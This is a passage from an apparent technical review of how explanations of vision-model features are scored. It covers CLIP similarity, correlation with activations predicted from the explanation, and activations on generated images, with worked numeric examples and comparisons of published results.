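One way to include other images is to adapt a test from the captioning paper mentioned above, which also checks whether a caption can retrieve its own image from a collection. For a feature, the evaluator would rank all images by their cosine similarity with the explanation and check whether strongly activating images come first. This is the AUROC with activation as truth, using CLIP similarities in place of labels. An offset shared by all images doesn't affect the result. Images of bare branches would lower the score of "bird on a branch" if they activate the feature strongly enough to be in the positive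 group.

### Attributes, relations and regions

*RA-ClipScore* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, suggests two possible reasons why CLIP is weak on details. CLIP's training makes texts compete for each image, which may strengthen the dominant attribute and suppress others that are also present. CLIP also compresses the whole image into one vector, which limits information about particular regions. The paper adds that subtracting the average embedding solves neither problem.

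Gu and colleagues found nearly constant CLIP scores on bird photographs, which fits this account. But the scores do not show whether the encoder missed the details or the explanations all named the same coarse concept.

CLIP's training also does little to teach it word order. To match "a bird above a branch" with its picture, the encoders have to distinguish that caption from the others in the batch, which will rarely include "a branch above a bird". A model that ignored word order could do nearly as well. An evaluator can test an explanation that depends on a relation, such as "sky above train tracks", by swapping the nouns and recomputing the score. If the score hardly changes, it is evidence for sky and tracks but not for their arrangement.

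### Effects of masks, crops and wording

Masking the images creates another problem, because they probably look unlike most of the images CLIP was trained on. Its training data was 400 million image–caption pairs collected online (*Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving*, 2026), and probably few of those images showed a handful of patches on a black background. When a feature is active on 5% of an image, the other 95% is black. The embedding may then partly reflect the black area and the jagged outline of the patches, which are the same regardless of the explanation.

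Cropping avoids the black area but turns the region into a close-up. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that close-ups raise CLIP scores, which could distort its comparison of images with and without an object. A feature with a small active region might therefore score higher than one with a large region because its crops are tighter. A version of CLIP that takes the mask as a separate input would leave the image intact, but its scores would need a new baseline.

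The wording of the explanation also affects the score. Liang and colleagues put class names into a template before embedding them, "a photo of" for everyday objects and "a centered satellite photo of" for satellite images. Zhang and colleagues shorten their explanations to a phrase, while Ferrando and colleagues prompt for a full sentence. The average scores in the two papers are about 0.24 and 0.19, but the images, the masking and the wording all differ, so the gap is little evidence of which explanations are better.

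Subtracting each explanation's similarity to random images can correct for some of this. Suppose "branches" has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with the top images and 0.19 with random ones, while "dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries" has 0.23 and 0.15. The short phrase has the higher raw score, but the long one has the larger margin, 0.08 compared with 0.05.

### When the explainer and the scoring model share an encoder

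CLIP-Dissect mislabelled some neurons in the early layers of a ResNet-152. It called a neuron that probably detects stripes "zebra" and one that probably detects blue "underwater". For a neuron that responds to white backgrounds, it missed the background. If an evaluator used CLIP to score these labels, "zebra" would probably do well, because CLIP-Dissect chose it using CLIP's similarity values. Human annotators made the same mistake with the blue neuron, describing it as underwater.

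The same risk exists when the explainer is a multimodal language model. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments with Gemma 3, the features come from a SigLIP encoder, a newer relative of CLIP, and the explainer processes the images with that same encoder. CLIP then scores the explanation. If both encoders associate stripes with zebras, the explanation and the score can be wrong in the same way.

Switching to another version of CLIP may not provide an independent check. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) found that the angles between image and text embeddings are strongly preserved across CLIP variants, even though the angles among images are not. Two versions could therefore rank explanations similarly because they make the same errors.

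SigLIP is closely related to CLIP, but some researchers already use it as a scoring model. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compared labelling methods before a human study by correlating SigLIP's predictions with real activations. CLIP-Dissect was among the better methods, perhaps partly because CLIP and SigLIP are similar. But INVERT, whose labels come from human annotations, also did well, so that similarity cannot fully account for the results.

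Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect may fail on specialised material such as astronomical images, and the CLIP score has the same weakness because it also depends on what CLIP has learned. An evaluator can test for this by taking some of the images and scoring correct descriptions supplied by experts alongside deliberately wrong descriptions. If CLIP does not reliably score the correct descriptions higher, a low score for a feature's explanation is not evidence that the explanation is wrong.

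## Correlation with activations predicted from the explanation

A model predicts from the explanation how active the feature should be on each image, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. This method can use every image, whereas the CLIP score uses only the images that activate the feature most. Oikarinen and colleagues tested metrics on features with known concepts, and correlation did best. However, the score also depends on which images the evaluator samples and which model makes the predictions.

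"Simulation" here means predicting activations from the text of an explanation, but the word has other meanings in this literature. Ferrando and colleagues also use it for masks that a segmentation model draws from the text. Some writers apply it loosely to tests on generated images, where the network computes real activations and no model predicts them. Oikarinen and colleagues use it for any evaluation that treats the activation as the truth and the concept as the prediction. Papers often call the predicting model a simulator, but it is called the predictor below.

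### Origin in language models

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the method's three steps as follows.

1. GPT-4 receives text excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short explanation.
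2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and a new excerpt, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. The evaluator compares the predicted activations with the real ones.

The usual comparison is the Pearson correlation. With real activations a_i, predicted activations s_i, and means ā and s̄, it is

r = Σ (a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √[Σ (a_i − ā)² · Σ (s_i − s̄)²]

A value of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Here are invented values for a feature that responds to train tracks:

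| Image | Real activation | Predicted from "train tracks" | Predicted from "train" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on open track | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Empty track | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Train with its rails hidden | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Beach | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The real activations have a mean of 3, and both sets of predictions have a mean of 4. For "train tracks", the products of the deviations add up to 46, so r = 46 / √(56 × 44) = 0.93. For "train", r = 26 / √(56 × 68) = 0.42. The second and third images cause the difference, and a score based only on the first image could not show it.

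Doubling every prediction or adding 5 to each would leave the correlation r unchanged, so the predictions only have to match the pattern of the activations, not their scale.

Bills and colleagues also used a stricter score, ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed. The score is 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if the predictions do no better than the neuron's mean activation. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

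Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports scores of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons. Bills and colleagues also worried that an explanation might predict activations well in a way people could not understand, for example if the explainer and the predictor shared a kind of code. They checked this with human judges, who preferred the explanations with higher scores.

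### Predicting patches and words

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, adapted the method to the multimodal model LLaVA 1.5. They sorted its neurons by the 50 image–text pairs that activated each one most. Visual neurons respond mainly to image patches, text neurons to words, and multimodal neurons to both. For example, one multimodal neuron was active on pictures of doughnuts and on the word "doughnut".

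Xu and colleagues scale each neuron's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, setting negative values to 0 and the maximum to 10. GPT-4o writes the explanation and predicts a value from 0 to 10 for each word. It could not locate objects precisely enough to do the same for image patches, so they use Grounded SAM 2, a segmentation model that takes text as input. Patches inside the region it marks get a prediction of 1 and all others get 0. The score of a multimodal neuron is the mean of its correlation over patches and its correlation over words.

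The concept mask is the same kind that Zhang and colleagues use for IoU, but correlation compares it with the full heatmap and so needs no activation threshold. In the 4-by-4 image from the earlier sections, the mask for "train" has a correlation of 0.70 with the activations. A mask of zeros and ones cannot represent how active each patch is, so even a mask that covered exactly the six active patches would score only 0.78. Unlike AUROC, correlation is sensitive to extreme values. If the most active train patch had an activation of 90 instead of 0.9, the score for "train" would fall from 0.70 to 0.45.

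Xu and colleagues explained 800 neurons of each type using five of each neuron's top 20 samples, and scored the explanations on another five of those 20. For comparison, they also wrote explanations from five random samples. They repeated the experiment on InternVL 2.5.

| Neurons | LLaVA, top samples | LLaVA, random samples | InternVL, top samples | InternVL, random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
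| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

The table can't show that visual neurons are harder to explain than text neurons, because the two scores come from different predictors, one of which can output only two values. The comparison within the visual row is safer, and there the explanations written from top samples scored barely higher than those written from random ones. Either the top samples hardly improved the explanations, or the segmentation model was too crude to detect the improvement.

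All the scores also come from highly activating samples, so an explanation loses nothing for also fitting images on which the neuron is inactive.

### Predicting whole images

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, predict one activation per image instead of one per patch. Their predictor is a version of SigLIP, the newer relative of CLIP. For an image with embedding v and a concept with text embedding t, the estimated probability that the image contains the concept is

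P(concept | image) = σ(α·(t·v) + α·β)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng added broader categories to ImageNet's labels, then fitted α and β to these labels so that the output would resemble human judgements. They chose SigLIP partly because, unlike CLIP, it is trained to score each image–caption pair separately, which suits images that contain several concepts.

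For an explanation with a single label, this probability is the predicted activation. Oikarinen and Weng also introduce explanations with several weighted concepts. Suppose the explanation is 2 × "snow" + 1 × "dog", and an image has a probability of 0.9 for snow and 0.2 for a dog. The predicted activation is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0. One real neuron in a ResNet-50 activates strongly for snow and skiing and less strongly for dog-like animals. The older methods they compared identified only the snow.

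They argue that an evaluation should cover such lower activations because these also affect the network's output. They set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero and measured how accuracy and loss changed on every image. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most, out of 50,000, accounted for only 1.5% of its total impact, and the top 10% accounted for 31%.

The score therefore uses 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images that were not used to write the explanations. This is practical because SigLIP has to embed the images only once. Each new explanation then needs only its text embeddings and some multiplications, whereas Bills and colleagues had to run GPT-4 again for every explanation and excerpt.

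For the last block of the ResNet-50, labels from CLIP-Dissect had an average correlation of 0.19, and weighted explanations chosen with a different SigLIP model reached 0.38. A correlation of 0.38 means that a linear function of the predictions can account for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variance in the activations. The ablation scores were lower, at 0.02 and 0.07 respectively. The weighted explanations contained 4.7 concepts on average, so part of their advantage comes from including more concepts.

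Whole-image prediction suits features near the output but ignores where in the image a feature is active. In the first block of the same network, the average correlation for the weighted explanations fell to 0.23. Oikarinen and Weng think this is partly because these neurons are harder to describe and partly because the predictor ignores location. The correlation is undefined for a dead feature, one that is never active, because the denominator is zero. About 5% of the neurons they studied in one vision transformer were dead, and leaving them out raised the average for the weighted explanations from 0.35 to 0.36.

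### What top-and-random sampling hides

When each prediction takes a lot of compute, evaluators score a small sample of inputs. A purely random sample may contain none that activate the feature, so Bills and colleagues also reported scores from top-and-random sampling, which mixes top-activating and random excerpts. Oikarinen and colleagues reproduce this method with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 drawn at random.

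Few of the sampled inputs can show that an explanation is too general. EleutherAI gives the example of a language-model feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" fits every top-activating excerpt. Only a "stop" in some other context would show that it is too broad, and a random excerpt may not contain one.

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction g of the inputs, always at the same strength. Its explanation covers all of these inputs and an equal number of inactive ones. Assume the predictor applies the explanation perfectly.

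1. A random input is one of the wrongly added ones with probability g.
2. All 25 random inputs miss them with probability (1 − g)^25.
3. At least one exposes the error with probability 1 − (1 − g)^25.

| Feature active on | Chance that 25 random inputs expose the error |
|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 93% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |

If no sampled input exposes the error, predictions and activations agree on the whole sample and the correlation is 1. For a feature active on 1% of inputs, it would take about 260 random inputs to have a 93% chance of including at least one on which the feature is active. For a feature active on 0.1% of inputs, it would take about 2,600. Many SAE latents are active on 0.1% of inputs or less.

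Even an exposed error lowers the correlation only slightly, because the 25 top-activating inputs keep it high. The next table compares three explanations of a feature that is active on 1% of inputs.

| Explanation covers | Correlation on all data | Correlation on the 50 sampled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| exactly the active inputs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| half the active inputs | 0.71 | about 0.58 |
| all active inputs and as many others | 0.70 | 1.00 in 78% of samples, 0.96 in most of the rest |

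On all the data, the two wrong explanations score almost the same. In the mixed sample, the narrow one scores much worse and the broad one usually looks perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues note that oversampling the top inputs makes correlation behave more like recall. They think this explains why some of Bills and colleagues' explanations had very high correlations, even though earlier work found that their F1 scores were fairly low.

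### Reweighting the sample

The evaluator can correct for uneven sampling by weighting each input. If an input has probability p under uniform sampling and probability q under the method used, its weight is p/q. The means, standard deviations and products in the correlation all use these weights.

Suppose the dataset has 50,000 images, and the evaluator samples 25 of the 100 that activate the feature most and 25 of the other 49,900. Each sampled top image then stands for 4 images, and each of the others stands for 1,996. If the feature is active only on the top 100, and an over-general explanation wrongly predicts activation on one of the other 25 sampled images but is otherwise correct, the correlation falls from 0.96 without weights to 0.21 with them.

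The true value may be far from 0.21. If the explanation wrongly covers 100 images, the correlation on all the data is 0.71, but the weighted sample would give 1.00 about 95% of the time and 0.21 in most other cases. Weighting corrects the proportions, but it makes the estimate very noisy when errors are rare and cannot reveal an error absent from the sample.

*Beyond Top Activations* therefore also changes how the sample is drawn, in this case for human raters, whose labels for a full dataset would cost about $600 per explanation. It uses SigLIP for a cheap first estimate of which images contain the concept, and is then more likely to sample images for which the product of the standardised activation and the standardised estimate is far from zero. In its tests, this required about 30 times fewer labelled images than uniform sampling for the same error.

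Those tests used the label that correlated best with each neuron, so the saving may be smaller for bad explanations. In the earlier example of a feature that is active on 1% of inputs and an explanation that covers 2%, the product is about 70 for the correctly covered inputs and about −0.7 for the wrongly added ones. Even with perfect guesses, the wrongly added inputs would make up about 1% of the sample, no more than under uniform sampling. An evaluator who suspects that an explanation is too general could reserve part of the sample for inputs that probably contain the concept but hardly activate the feature.

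The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that even with this method, the correlation is off by about 20 to 25% on average when 180 images are rated by three people each. When the predictor takes as little compute as SigLIP, scoring every image is simpler.

### Errors of the predictor

A low correlation can mean that the explanation is wrong, that the feature has no simple description, or that the predictor fails to apply a correct explanation. Oikarinen and Weng believe the second cause accounts for much of their low scores, but they also tested the third by rescoring the same explanations of the same neurons with a CLIP model instead of SigLIP. The table gives the average correlations for the last block of two networks.

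| Explanation method | ResNet-50, SigLIP predicts | ResNet-50, CLIP predicts | ResNet-18, SigLIP predicts | ResNet-18, CLIP predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.100 | 0.204 | 0.163 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.079 | 0.156 | 0.128 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.173 | 0.221 | 0.195 |
| Weighted concepts, from labels | 0.292 | 0.255 | 0.339 | 0.283 |
| Weighted concepts, from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.296 | 0.437 | 0.315 |

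Every score fell, by 8 to 28%, but the order of the methods stayed the same. This is better evidence about the scoring model than La Rosa and Gilpin's comparison of segmenters, where the explanations changed along with the masks. The rankings seem fairly robust here, but a fixed pass mark would be arbitrary. With a pass mark of 0.3, the average for SigLIP's weighted concepts on the ResNet-50 would pass with one predictor and fail with the other.

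The size of the fall also suggests that a predictor favours explanations from related models. When CLIP replaced SigLIP as the predictor, scores fell most for explanations chosen with SigLIP, and their lead over the label-based ones shrank by half on the ResNet-50 and by two thirds on the ResNet-18. Scores fell least on both networks for CLIP-Dissect, which chooses its labels with CLIP. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models as explainer and predictor, and their results suggest that two models from the same family are not different enough.

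Vocabulary can cause a similar bias. Some label-based explanations contain names such as "leporid", a member of the rabbit family. If the predictor does not associate the word with rabbits, a correct explanation would score poorly.

Rare features suffer most from a weak predictor. Suppose an explanation is exactly right, so the feature has activation 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. The predictor's raw output varies with a standard deviation of 1 within each group of images, but is higher by d on average when the concept is present. If a share g of the images contains the concept, then

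r = d·√(g(1 − g)) / √(1 + d²·g(1 − g))

With d = 2, the predictor separates the two groups well: its AUROC is 0.92 if its outputs are normally distributed. But the correlation is only 0.51 for a concept in 10% of images, 0.20 for one in 1%, and 0.06 for one in 0.1%. It falls because, as the concept gets rarer, more of the variance in the predictor's outputs comes from small differences among the images without it.

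Calibration can reduce this noise. A well-placed σ pushes most of the low outputs close to zero, so they vary less. But if β is poorly set, many ordinary images may get high probabilities. False positives on 1% of images would cut the score of a perfect explanation of a 1% feature from 1 to about 0.70. The over-general explanation gets the same score with a perfect predictor, so readers can't distinguish the two errors from the score alone.

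Such differences may partly explain why published scores vary so much. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) correlated activations with SigLIP similarities for 100 neurons in the last layer before the classifier of an ImageNet ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect's labels had a mean correlation of 0.033, compared with 0.187 in Oikarinen and Weng's study of the same layer. The two studies scored different sets of neurons, so calibration is only one possible reason for the gap.

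People also make errors when predicting activations. *Beyond Top Activations* measured an error rate of about 13% among crowdworkers who judged whether clear concepts such as "lizard" were present in an image. If one such rater labelled every image, and the errors were random, a perfect explanation of a feature active on 1% of images would score about 0.21. A majority vote of three would raise this to 0.39. The paper makes better use of the same ratings by combining them with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1%, the concept is still unlikely after a single "yes" and becomes probable only when several raters say "yes".

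## Activation on images generated from the explanation

An evaluator can score an explanation by giving it to an image generator as a prompt, running the generated images through the network that contains the feature, and comparing the feature's activations on them with its activations on ordinary control images. Scoring by correlation requires a model or a person to judge whether each image shows the concept, but this method does not. It can also test an explanation such as "train tracks" when the available dataset has no pictures of railways. The score still depends on a second model, the image generator, which may draw something other than what the explanation means.

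### Prompts, controls and two scores

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues introduced a general procedure of this kind for vision models in *CoSy* in 2024. It has four steps.

1. Insert the explanation into a prompt and generate 50 images with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an openly available image generator. The prompt is "realistic photo of a close up of …" for networks that recognise objects and "photo of …" for those that recognise scenes.
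2. Run these images and the control images through the network. The controls are validation images from the dataset that the network learned from, such as the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.
3. Average each activation map to get one number per image.
4. Compare the two groups of numbers.

The comparison uses two scores. One is AUROC, here the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the feature more than the control image does. Like INVERT's formula, this one gives no points for ties, so it needs a correction for sparse latents. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

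MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on controls) / standard deviation on controls

Suppose a feature has activations of 4, 5 and 9 on three generated images and 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 on five controls. The generated image has the higher activation in 13 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.87. The means are 6 and 2, and dividing their difference by the controls' standard deviation of 2.35 gives a MAD of about 1.7. If the 9 were a 90, the AUROC would be the same but the MAD would rise to 13.2. MAD therefore reflects how strongly the images activate the feature, but a single extreme image can dominate it.

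AUROC reaches its maximum once every generated image activates the feature more strongly than every control image. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that this happens often, so their labelling method, LINE, compares candidate explanations by the feature's mean activation on the images generated from each one.

Generating the images is slow. Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes on three V100 GPUs to make 50 images for each of three explanations. At that rate, scoring one explanation for each of 8,192 SAE latents would take about 23 days.

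MAIA (Shaham et al., 2024) also relies on generated images. It is a multimodal language model agent that investigates a neuron with tools for selecting, generating and editing images. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the score used to evaluate its explanations as a variant of MAD on generated images.

### Checks on neurons with known labels

Kopf and colleagues first tested their scores on the output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where the correct explanation of each neuron is its class name. For 50 neurons in each network, they compared the correct name with randomly chosen class names.

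| Network | AUROC, correct name | AUROC, random name | MAD, correct name | MAD, random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

Both scores separate correct names from random ones by a wide margin. But a random class name is usually very different from the correct one, so the test doesn't show whether the scores can detect a slightly wrong name, such as the wrong breed of dog.

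A network might also respond differently to generated images than to photographs. To check, Kopf and colleagues compared each output neuron's activations on generated images and real photographs of its class. The median was slightly higher for generated images in all four networks, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. The classes are mostly concrete things such as coffee mugs, so the result may not extend to explanations that are harder to draw.

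They also repeated the image generation with ten random seeds for six classes. The AUROC averaged 0.998 and hardly varied. But scores this close to the maximum have little room to vary, so the choice of seed could still matter for a mediocre explanation.

### The 2024 ranking and a later repetition

The main experiment in *CoSy* compared three description methods on 50 random neurons from a late hidden layer of each of six networks. The methods were MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which was limited to single labels. Each cell gives the average AUROC, then the average MAD.

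| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
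| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

MILAN comes last in every row. INVERT has a higher AUROC than CLIP-Dissect in four networks, but CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD in five. Kopf and colleagues warn that AUROC may favour INVERT, which picks its labels by AUROC. With 50 neurons per network, gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 in AUROC are also too small to mean much.

MILAN's low scores are ambiguous. MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", and Kopf and colleagues think SDXL's difficulty in drawing these contributed significantly to the low scores. They add that an explanation should be understandable in any case. This is a fair objection to "nothing", but "white areas" is easy to understand and could be correct for a neuron that responds to white backgrounds.

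The same ambiguity affects Kopf and colleagues' comparison of layers. In a ResNet-18, every method generally scored lower in the early layers, and they conclude that the explanations are less accurate there. But early neurons tend to respond to simple patterns that are hard to name and draw, so part of the drop may come from the image generator.

In 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues reran the benchmark with 100 neurons per network. For the same layer of the ImageNet ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.87, and INVERT's fell from 0.96 to 0.88. The two methods still have similar scores, but both drops are larger than we would expect from drawing a different sample of neurons. Details of the set-up probably matter too, so scores from different papers are not interchangeable even when the network, layer and metric are the same.

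### Raw activations have no common scale

Ferrando and colleagues use a simpler measure, the synthetic activation score. They generate images from the explanation with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, average the feature's activation over all positions in each image, and take the mean over the images. If three images have average activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the score is 0.5. They also report AUROC, using random images from the ImageNet test set as controls.

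A synthetic activation score is hard to interpret without knowing the feature's usual activations. In Gemma 3's image encoder, explanations written from masked top-activating images scored an average of 0.33 at a middle layer and 1.45 at a later one. AUROC rose only from 0.72 to 0.78, so much of the difference in synthetic activation may be due to larger activations in the later layer's SAE.

The scale of an SAE's activations is arbitrary. Multiplying all its encoder weights and biases by ten and dividing its decoder weights by ten keeps the same latents active and the reconstruction unchanged, but it makes every synthetic activation score ten times as high.

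Features in the same layer can also differ in scale. If one feature reaches an activation of 10 on its best images and another reaches only 0.25, a score of 2 is weak for the first, while a score of 0.2 is strong for the second. When Ferrando and colleagues selected features for a map of what the SAE had learned, they dropped those whose best explanation had a synthetic activation score below 0.3 or an IoU below 0.2. The activation threshold would remove the second feature here, even though images generated from its explanation produce 80% of its maximum activation.

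MAD removes the units by dividing by the standard deviation of the controls, but it still depends on how rare the feature is. Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 on a share g of the controls and at 0 on the rest, and every generated image activates it at strength 1. Then

MAD = (1 − g) / √(g(1 − g)) = √((1 − g)/g)

MAD is 3.0 for a feature active on 10% of the controls, 9.9 for one active on 1%, and 31.6 for one active on 0.1%, even though the generated images activate all three fully. If a feature is never active on the controls, its MAD is undefined. In the test with known labels, the correct names had an average MAD of 6.46 in one network and 13.12 in another. MAD is therefore suitable for comparing several explanations of one feature, but not for comparing explanations of different features or networks.

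Oikarinen and colleagues define "MAD" without this division, as the plain difference between the two means, so their version has the same problem with units as the synthetic activation score.

### Why "black cat" can score as well as "cat"

All of these scores favour explanations that are too specific. Suppose a feature responds equally to all cats, and cats appear in 1% of the controls. The evaluator scores the explanations "cat" and "black cat", counting ties as half.

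1. Every image generated from either explanation shows a cat, so all of them activate the feature equally.
2. Each generated image outranks the 99% of controls without cats and ties with the 1% that show cats.
3. The AUROC is 0.99 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.995 for both explanations.

Both explanations also get the same MAD, 9.9, and the same synthetic activation score. If black cats activate the feature slightly more than other cats do, "black cat" scores higher than the correct explanation on both metrics.

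The control images cannot reveal the error because they are unlabelled. In this example, 500 of the 50,000 control images activate the feature as strongly as the generated ones, and the AUROC is 0.995 whatever those 500 images show. "Cat" is a complete explanation if they show cats, but it describes only part of what the feature responds to if they show the fronts of cars, as with the polysemantic Inception neuron.

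Switching to IoU would not solve this, because the evaluation treats the 50 generated images as the only ones with the concept. The 500 cats among the controls would count as errors, so even the correct explanation would get an IoU of only 50/550 = 0.09. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that AUROC and MAD suit generated images because missing labels hardly affect them. For the same reason, these metrics cannot detect an explanation that leaves out half of the concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on them alone.

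Results from Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that this bias affects real comparisons. They scored four methods on generated images and by correlation with SigLIP's predictions on real images. One method, Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), captions cropped regions of the top images and has a language model summarise the captions. A bug affected DnD's results on vision transformers, so the table averages only the four ResNets.

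| Method | AUROC | MAD | Correlation on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 4.52 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 3.58 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 2.22 | 0.033 |
| DnD | 0.83 | 2.82 | 0.058 |

DnD has the lowest AUROC but the highest correlation, although its lead over LINE is negligible. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute its poor results on generated images to cropping, which leads to overly broad descriptions such as "various perched creatures". They also suggest that the benchmark may favour specific concepts, while correlation covers the full range of activations. The correlations are all very low and SigLIP has its own biases, so this comparison does not prove that DnD's explanations are better.

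An explanation that is too broad, such as "animal" for a cat feature, should score badly because many of the generated images would not contain cats. But this only works if the generator produces a wide variety of animals. If it mostly produces cats, "animal" will look like a good explanation. Kopf and colleagues generated 50 images for "ladybug", 50 for "pug", and 50 for each broader category that contains them, up to "entity". Images from broad prompts were no more varied than those from narrow ones. The experiment covered only two classes, so it is unclear how common this problem is.

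### How the generator affects the score

Kopf and colleagues measured how closely generated images resemble real photographs of the same class. They used 50 classes from ImageNet and 50 from the scene collection Places365, with five prompts and two generators, SDXL and Stable Cascade. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the images' CLIP embeddings for three of the prompts.

| Prompt | ImageNet, SDXL | ImageNet, Stable Cascade | Places365, SDXL | Places365, Stable Cascade |
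|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a painting of …" | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| "photo of …" | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of …" | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Asking for a painting lowers the similarity to photographs by 0.05 to 0.08, while the choice between the two generators changes it by at most 0.03. These numbers don't measure the effect on an explanation's score. A close-up could raise the score without looking less realistic, because the object fills more of the frame. If a feature has an activation of 8 on every patch of an object and 0 elsewhere, its average activation is 0.8 when the object covers 10% of the image and 4.8 when it covers 60%.

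Generated images of a class also resemble one another much more than they resemble photographs of it. For SDXL with the close-up prompt, two generated images of the same ImageNet class had an average similarity of 0.89, while a generated image and a photograph of that class averaged 0.72. For Stable Cascade, the figures were 0.94 and 0.69. Fifty such images are a weaker test than fifty varied photographs, because they may all share the same viewpoint, lighting or background.

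Zaigrajew and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the generator affects the score. In LINE, a language model proposes an explanation, SDXL draws five images of it, and the mean activation on these images guides the next proposal. The benchmark also uses SDXL, so LINE may find explanations that work especially well with this generator. When LINE used a different generator, FLUX.1, its benchmark scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. The correlation on real images was about the same with either generator, which suggests that the explanations were equally good and that LINE had benefited from sharing a generator with the benchmark.

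Image generators cannot draw some explanations. For example, SDXL failed to draw "weighted axis", an abstract label produced by LINE. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that such failures are easy to spot in the images. They expect similar failures in fields such as medical and satellite imaging, where good generators may not exist. An expert would have to inspect the images there, since other viewers might not recognise a wrong one.

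Context added by the generator is harder to notice. A generator prompted with "bird" will often draw one on a branch. These images would activate a feature that responds to branches, so the wrong explanation "bird" would score well. "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", which Ferrando and colleagues give as an example of contextual bias, would score even better because the prompt mentions a branch. An evaluator could test for this by also generating images of birds on a lawn and of branches without birds, then checking that the images match the prompts.

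### Combining generated images with recall on real ones

The share of generated images that strongly activate a feature estimates precision. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend pairing such an estimate with a measure of recall on real images. In a 2023 study of language models, Huang and colleagues measured precision on generated text and recall on existing text labelled by a model, then combined the two into an F1 score. For vision, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having people judge whether the explanation fits real images that strongly activate the feature.

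Suppose an evaluator generates 50 images from each explanation of the cat feature and collects 100 real images that strongly activate the feature. All 100 real images show cats, and 20 of the cats are black. Of the 50 images generated from the explanation "animal", 5 show cats.

| Explanation | Precision, generated images | Recall, real images | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 50/50 = 1 | 100/100 = 1 | 1 |
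| black cat | 50/50 = 1 | 20/100 = 0.2 | 0.33 |
| animal | 5/50 = 0.1 | 100/100 = 1 | 0.18 |

The combined score ranks "cat" first and needs no labels for the controls. But it requires an activation threshold, and its precision still depends on the images the generator produces.

Recall must also be measured on more than the top few real images. The explanation "bird on a branch" would have perfect recall on the branch feature's top five images, which all show birds, and perfect precision on generated images. But if only 60 of the 100 most activating images include a bird, recall on all 100 is 0.6 and the F1 score falls from 1 to 0.75.

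Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest having a model estimate whether the concept is present in each image, including the controls. The evaluator could then use IoU or correlation without counting unlabelled cats as errors.

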